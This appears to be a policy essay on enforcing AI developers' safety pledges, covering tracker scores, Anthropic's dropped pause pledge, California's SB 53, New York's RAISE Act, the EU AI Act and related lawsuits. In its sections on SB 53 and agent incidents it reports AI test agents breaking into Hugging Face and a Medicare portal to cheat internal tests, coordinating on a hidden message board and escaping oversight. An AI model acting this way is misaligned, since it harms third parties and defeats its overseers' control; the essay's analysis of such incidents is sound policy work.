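The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three tests. The highest average was 92%, for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but eight companies received full marks because their models produced neither. The other eight averaged 84%.

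A company can score zero without having broken a promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it kept the promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests that future commitments should require a public progress report, for example after six months, which would put a company that published nothing in breach.

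A company that keeps a promise without disclosing it gets the same mark as one that ignores the promise. Such false bad marks weaken the incentive to be honest, as they did in credit reporting. Unlike in credit reporting, though, an AI company can usually correct the mark by publishing more. The scores therefore put more pressure on companies to disclose what they do than to do it well.

### Google's late safety report

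On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers and developers, and within days to free users. But it didn't publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Google had promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations, and in Seoul to be open about how it was applying its framework. It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release that it had tested for safety, and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one on April 28.

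Whether this broke a promise depends on what counts as a release. If a safety report is meant to let outsiders object before a model can do harm, the label "experimental" shouldn't matter once millions of people can use the model. But the pledges didn't define a release or set a deadline for the report, so Google could argue that its report was on time.

Journalists and campaigners noticed the gap within days. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

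The first two steps of reputational enforcement, noticing the lapse and spreading word of it, worked well here. But the lawmakers' letter carried no penalty, and it came months after Google had published the missing information. Google DeepMind got a C in both the December 2025 and July 2026 indexes. Companies seldom explain publicly why they chose an AI model, so outsiders would find it nearly impossible to detect a few lost customers. Losses that outsiders can't see do little to warn other developers.

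### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for many other companies' frameworks. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the protections were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this promise.

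Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now divides its old commitments into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

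The argument is easy to put in terms of the simple game. Suppose a pause costs a developer one round's income, 1, and that rivals who keep going also take a share h of its later business. Breaking the pledge would instead cost it a share c of its later business, on average, through lost trust. Pausing is the better choice when

(c − h) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1.

With d = 0.9, c has to be about 0.11 higher than h. If every developer pauses, h is zero, and the threat of losing 11% of later business is enough. If rivals keep going and take 20%, the threatened loss has to be 31%. A company that would keep a pledge if its rivals also paused may therefore break it if they don't, even if customers care about it just as much.

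This explains why Anthropic might not keep such a promise, but the problem was just as foreseeable in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the first version of the policy already had a footnote letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to any case where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the pause pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

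Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also changed the policy because the old version gave it an incentive to decide that a model hadn't reached a dangerous level. Admitting that a model had reached that level could force the company to pay for very costly protections or stop work.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and mainly cut back its future commitments. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. In return, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and to grade itself against those goals. Outside review of the risk reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favorably, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company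 wouldn't keep.

### What the revision cost

Williams and Freund write that the revision led some people to lose confidence in Anthropic's commitments. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the reviewers urged the company to reverse it.

Anthropic's score barely changed, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published two months before the revision, to 2.66 in the edition after it. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer in between. The reviewers may also have thought that the new risk reports made up for the withdrawn pledge. But a company that looked only at its grade would conclude that it had withdrawn its best-known promise without penalty.

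Staff departures are harder to interpret. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on February 16 that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic. The new policy took effect eight days later, so their resignations can't simply count as a reaction to it.

Anthropic lost a government contract in 2026 because it held to its limits on how its model could be used. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use, which Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Keeping its word lost it business, contrary to the usual account of reputation. Other customers may have admired the refusal, so the net effect is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that customers will reward it for being strict.

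Customers who want to punish a company for weakening its pledge also need another company to buy from. A wholesaler who read a bad report on one storekeeper could sell to another, but Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened their pause pledges, and the remaining companies in the index scored lower than those three and Anthropic. Anthropic's revision may make it easier for others to follow, as Williams and Freund fear, but the trend had already begun. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

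### Judges without a penalty

Judging whether somebody has broken a rule is the only one of a private order's four functions that the trackers perform in full. They also keep the records. They have some influence over the rules, since METR proposed the idea of a framework and SaferAI's criteria show companies what a stronger one would contain. But developers decide what goes into their frameworks and can change them at any time, as Anthropic did. Nobody supervises the trackers. If one makes a mistake, the developer can complain, answer the next survey or publish better evidence.

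The trackers can't punish anyone themselves, but Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. There is some evidence that AI companies do too. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after news reports revealed its restrictive rules against criticizing the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). No other company in that edition had published its full policy, but Anthropic had done so by the following summer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index after it published a more detailed framework and did more testing.

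Publishing a policy is much easier for a company than delaying a model. In the simple game, a small threat is enough when the temptation to break a promise is small, so it makes sense that publicity gets companies to release documents but has not kept their pause pledges intact. The laws that now require frameworks may also be partly responsible for the improved documents, because several companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached.

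The Frontier Model Forum, an AI developers' association for safety, could in principle punish its members. It had six members when the White House study scored them, and they took the top six places, with an average of 74% against 41% for the other companies. Careful companies may simply have been more likely to join, the opposite of what happened in Responsible Care. The diamond dealers' club could suspend a member who ignored a ruling because most of the other members had kept their word. But four of the six forum members in the study have weakened their pause pledges, so enforcing those pledges would mean punishing most of that group.

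## Laws that hold AI developers to their published safety rules

California's attorney general can now fine an AI developer that ignores its own safety framework, which the groups that grade developers can't do. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has imposed legal duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025.

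Under the American laws, developers still write most of the rules, but the state decides whether they have broken them and punishes them if they have. SB 53 has had little use so far. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety practices, it relied on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. (A hundred thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total.) Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have the heaviest duties.

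The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The law covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

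*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the protections that follow, the use of outside evaluators, security against theft, and risks from models the company uses only internally.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. Google defended its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the release was only experimental. That defense would be much weaker under SB 53, which treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they have access mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

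The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't see the incident reports or the summaries, but the office must publish anonymized incident totals every year from 2027.

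Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. A developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who complained monthly updates. These reports could give the state inside information that the trackers lack, but this part of the law doesn't cover contractors or most employees.

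Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 18 hours of sales. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month before its promised safeguards are ready, and the state has an even chance of proving the violation. The fine would have to be $200 million to cancel the gain. A court could find several violations, but it would take 200 at the maximum penalty to reach that amount. Most deterrence must therefore come from other lawsuits or from damage to the company's reputation, which may be greater after a court ruling than after a bad grade from a campaign group.

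### How a pledge became a legal duty

OpenAI was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards to keep models with "high" cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI would mainly have faced bad publicity and perhaps a lower grade for ignoring that rule. Since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI has been legally required to follow the rule, although no legislator wrote or approved it.

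OpenAI can still choose its thresholds, tests and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 gives officials no power to reject a change for being poorly justified.

A company can therefore withdraw a promise openly without breaking SB 53. The law may never have covered Anthropic's pause pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, as a voluntary policy.

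SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vague. A company can be fined for failing to install a named safeguard it promised before release, but it will rarely be fined over a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Many frameworks were vague before the law took effect, so the law can't be the original cause, but it could discourage companies from making their frameworks more precise.

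### The Midas Project's accusations

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards its own safety framework required.

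*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report.

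OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. But it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

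SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's admission that it was ambiguous could help either side. If the clarification changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days under the law to publish the change and justify it. The company could perhaps have avoided much of the dispute by openly rewriting the rule before releasing the model.

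The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its new Astra models, including assessments of the danger of losing control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No company appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 by early December.

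### An attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long task on its own, for example by writing and running programs. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) cites a METR investigation that found that 1,200 agents took part in unauthorized activity that month and had used a hidden message board to discuss ways to pass the tests.

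California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

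The law's exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing something else, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation it was running. OpenAI arguably should have reported agents that planned together in secret, but the state evidently didn't accept that argument, and proving a greater risk of catastrophe would be difficult.

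Legislators had narrowed this part of the bill before it passed. A California State Assembly analysis lists a change that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, so an earlier version might have covered the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other incidents, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents a company has not disclosed.

### Suing over a false pledge without a new law

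Federal law already bans deceptive business practices, and the states have their own versions. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that would matter to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a company tells customers that it tests every model before release and it doesn't, the statement can be illegal, even if the company was free to say nothing about safety.

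Online privacy policies became enforceable in much the same way. Although the US had no general federal privacy law, in 1998 the FTC accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of breaking its own promises about members' personal information. Facebook settled similar charges in 2012 by accepting an FTC order. Breaking the order carried much larger penalties than breaking the original promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

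Safety pledges are harder to challenge as deceptive. A company that sincerely plans to pause development and later announces a change of mind probably hasn't deceived anyone. Vague promises are hard to prove false, and the government may have to show that customers cared about them. A claim about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", is easier to check against company records.

California's case against OpenAI includes a claim of this kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments. It alleges that OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day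 attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted one violation for each of a million misled customers could impose up to $2.5 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion over both the number of violations and the size of the penalty.

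Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. That response wouldn't excuse a false statement about OpenAI's own testing, even if other labs have the same problem. But it is a reasonable objection to treating OpenAI as unusually careless, particularly since OpenAI has disclosed incidents that another company could have hidden.

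Florida had sued OpenAI in June, mainly over the safety of ChatGPT. Four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, and the others include negligence, product liability and fraud, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The suit also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

Private citizens have tried to enforce pledges too. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants a court to halt OpenAI's products there until the company puts its own safety measures in place, including an abandoned commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. Granting the request would turn a pledge into a court order, a big step for a judge to take when OpenAI never promised the plaintiff anything in a contract.

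California had another source of leverage over OpenAI because its attorney general oversees charities and a nonprofit controlled the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had negotiated concessions to ensure the company would prioritize safety. Few other developers would need a charity regulator's approval to restructure.

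### New York adds a regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out quite different from SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if lawmakers changed it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version drops the ban and mostly follows California in requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

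New York's version is stricter in a few ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, can write further rules. The office could, for example, require developers to publish more about their safety work without a new law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

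Large developers must also register with the office every two years and pay for its work, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. A compulsory fee similarly funds the American audit regulator. An early draft of the law would also have required developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

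### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while the others have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still binds Meta, so refusing the Code mainly means more work to prove compliance.

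The safety chapter covers much of what companies had promised in Seoul. A signatory must write a framework, define the level of risk it will accept, and justify its conclusion that a model stays below that level. Developers still choose many of the thresholds, but they have to consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission. They don't necessarily have to publish either document in full. Compared with California's rules, this can give the regulator more information but gives the public less.

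These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
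|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for systemic risk |
| Who writes the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer, with more detailed requirements in the Code |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
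| Start of duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Start of fines | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

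However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but because the Act regulates products on sale, it is still hard to apply to an accident involving an experimental model, like the one at Hugging Face.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the bargain that followed

California nearly adopted a stronger law in 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to undergo annual outside audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a disaster.

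OpenAI, Meta, Google and some investors opposed the bill and, unusually, so did eight of California's members of Congress. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, which could create a false sense of security about smaller models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report became a basis for SB 53.

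Wiener's second bill also became weaker before it passed. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An Assembly committee had chosen that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require audits. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower section, and made the risk assessments of internal models confidential.

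These compromises probably helped the bill pass, since most companies had already promised to do what it required. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have imposed more duties on OpenAI before and during training, but it is unclear whether they would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had a safety framework and still failed to contain the agents.

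The attack did change OpenAI's position. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted stronger security and mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in the article that such rules could form a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them, but that they might also be necessary. Most small companies would be exempt if the new rules kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

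### Federal preemption

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 different ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a valid regulation issued under such an act, and a court has to agree that the federal rule conflicts with or replaces the state law.

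In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still considering a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 was still in force, and New York's law was due to take effect within weeks.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict. SB 53 also preempts new city and county rules on the same risks.

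A single national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules. Whether it would improve safety depends on what replaces the state laws. In 2003, credit bureaus accepted new federal duties in return for permanent preemption of some state laws. AI companies could seek a similar bargain. If they got it, states would be unable to tighten the rules after an incident that Congress hadn't foreseen.

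### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block a risky training run, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

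This plan would address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its own pause pledge, because rivals would have to wait too. But the law would have to cover all serious competitors, and an American law can't directly control a Chinese lab that trains its models in China.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets a regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The charge isn't absurd, because Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and established companies often gain from expensive rules. The bond rating agencies also gained a great deal from rules that favored a few approved firms.

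But a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. A power to block training would mainly affect the few companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic. The greater risk of regulatory capture may come from details such as who chooses the evaluators and whether small companies must meet the same requirements. Evaluators whom the labs choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest that auditors had.

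The November 2026 midterm elections made a law more likely by giving Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

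### Did the agent incidents produce new laws?

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

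Officials reacted quickly to the July attack. Within a month, a California Assembly committee prepared a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued within about four months of the attack.

New statutes have been slower, but it is too early to say that the incidents have failed to produce one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and about five months have passed since the Hugging Face attack. The timing was also poor for legislation. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 about ten days before the legislature's session ended on August 31, and Congress was heading into an election.

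The incidents also did much less visible damage than the accounting frauds. Investors in Enron and WorldCom lost billions of dollars, and many employees lost their jobs and savings. The agents broke into computer systems, but no deaths or serious injuries are known. Future risk can still persuade legislators, but there are fewer victims to testify, and companies can more easily argue that they have fixed the problem.

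These incidents can't have caused the main AI laws, because California, New York and the EU had all acted before July 2026. Unlike the audit regulator, which was created after a scandal, SB 53 put existing promises into law before one. That may be part of the reason its fines are weak and its reporting rules narrow, since opponents could still call the dangers speculative.

Some legislators responded to the attack by asking for another pledge. On September 4, Wiener and two colleagues from New York and Illinois, including RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores, called on the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could start sooner than a statute and cover companies across the country, but the states would again have to rely on the companies to keep their word unless the pact's promises became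 part of the companies' legal frameworks or an official order.

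## What moves enforcement to the state, and how AI compares

The table below compares AI with the seven older cases. The second column lists the people harmed by the kind of failure the law addresses, or would address. In credit reporting, for example, they are consumers with false files, not lenders with bad debts. The last column gives the years from the start of the private arrangement to the main legal change.

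| Case | Who bears the harm | Can they punish it? | Trigger for state action | Functions that moved | What stayed private | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant law (England) | Sellers and lenders | Yes, by refusing credit | Merchants took disputes over bills to the common-law courts | Making rules, much of the judging | Arbitration | 100–200 |
| Credit reporting | Consumers with false files | No | Hearings and a television exposé | Supervising | Files and lending decisions | 129 |
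| Bond ratings | Investors | Partly, while they paid for ratings | Bond slump of 1931 for the first rule | Punishing low ratings, later supervising | The ratings | 22, then 97 |
| Auditing (US) | Investors | Hardly, since companies hire the auditor | Enron and WorldCom | Making audit rules, punishing, supervising | The audits and the accounting rules | 25 |
| Diamonds | Other dealers | Yes, by refusing to deal | None | None | Rules, judging, most punishment | No takeover in about 90 |
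| Nuclear power | Neighbors and other operators | Operators can, neighbors can't | The regulator came first | All four, before the private body existed | A second layer of inspection | 0 |
| Chemicals | Neighbors and other companies | Companies weakly, neighbors not at all | Bhopal, which led to a disclosure law | None of the program's own | Codes and certification | No takeover in 38 |
| AI | The public as well as customers | Customers can, others can't | No single scandal | Judging and punishing | Writing the rules, scoring | About 2 |

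No single cause fits every row. Three explanations, about scale, harm to outsiders, and politics, each fit some of them.

### Scale

Private enforcement may become too expensive as a trade grows. *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance* (Li, 2003) uses this idea to explain both the rapid growth of East Asian economies and their financial crisis in 1997. People who rely on personal ties don't need good courts, but they have to screen and monitor each partner themselves. They start with a brother, move on to cousins and old classmates, and end with strangers, who cost the most to check. A legal system costs a great deal to set up, but enforcing one more standard contract then costs almost nothing.

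Suppose every trader has to keep track of every other. A group of n traders has about 0.5n² pairs, so if checking each pair costs 1, private enforcement costs about 0.5n². Suppose public enforcement costs 100 to set up plus 5 for each trader, or 100 + 5n. With 10 traders, private enforcement costs 50 and public enforcement costs 150. With 20 traders, both cost 200. With 40, private enforcement costs 800 and public enforcement costs 300.

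The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI developers. With these invented numbers, checking one another would cost them about 40, while a public system would cost 145. On this account, private enforcement should work well in frontier AI, and the state has little reason to hurry to take over.

In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Dixit (2003) reaches a similar result by looking at how news spreads. Like Masten and Prüfer, Dixit places traders around a circle. If the circle is small enough, they all deal honestly with each other. As it grows, honest dealing usually declines, even between traders who used to trust each other.

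Dixit's lecture notes on the model, *Economic Governance 2* (2007), explain why. When new traders join on the far side of the circle, news of a cheat has farther to travel and may not reach everybody. The cheat also has more to lose, because the newcomers are valuable partners, but in Dixit's calculations the weaker spread of news usually matters more. Courts are worth their cost only once the circle is large. Medium-sized circles do worst because they are too big for gossip to prevent cheating but still too small to justify the cost of courts.

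Li describes a similar gap over time, in which newcomers can break up old business ties before reliable courts and accounts exist to replace them. AI may be in such a gap now, because several developers have weakened their pause pledges while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is still only $1 million per violation. But the developers weakened their pledges because the temptation to break them grew and rivals wouldn't make the same sacrifice, not because the number of developers grew.

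A partly effective law can even make such a gap worse. In another of Dixit's models, two partners cooperate informally because if either cheats, both have to fall back on a less valuable formal contract. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to each, a partner who cheats gets 40 that year, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If the formal contract is worth 6 a year, cheating brings 40 + 6/0.1 = 100 and honesty brings 10 + 10/0.1 = 110, so they cooperate. If better courts raise the contract's value to 8, cheating brings 120, so cooperation ends and both get 8 a year from then on instead of 10. A legal minimum for sharing safety findings could likewise make AI developers less willing to share more than the minimum, although there is no clear sign of this so far.

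Credit reporting is the clearest evidence that scale does not generally explain why enforcement moves to the state. Private bureaus had files on more than 110 million people before Congress regulated them. They could do this because a bureau with a central file checks each borrower once, so its costs grow in proportion to the number of borrowers rather than the square of that number. The AI trackers keep the same kind of central file on developers.

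Private bodies can also share information with one another. Dixit, in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, models a system in which a monitor watches each small market and reports any cheating to the other markets' monitors. The world's diamond exchanges work much like this. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade* points out that real global exports have grown thirteenfold since 1960 without any world government to enforce contracts. It estimates that state enforcement raises trade between countries by 15 to 38%, a substantial gain but small next to that growth.

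Auditing is evidence against the scale explanation, since Congress took over much of the enforcement even though only five firms dominated the profession. Scale fits the growth of English commercial law reasonably well, but it can't explain why AI laws arrived within about two years.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Reputation works when the people at risk can take their business elsewhere. A diamond dealer can refuse to lend to a cheat, but someone who lives next to a chemical plant has no trade with it to cut off. If outsiders bear most of the harm, even perfectly informed customers won't punish a company enough.

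Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $50 million and prevents $400 million of expected damage, $40 million of it to customers and $360 million to everyone else. Customers would pay at most $40 million more for the safer model, so the developer would lose money by installing the safeguard. A better scorecard wouldn't change this, because the example already assumes that customers are fully informed about the risk.

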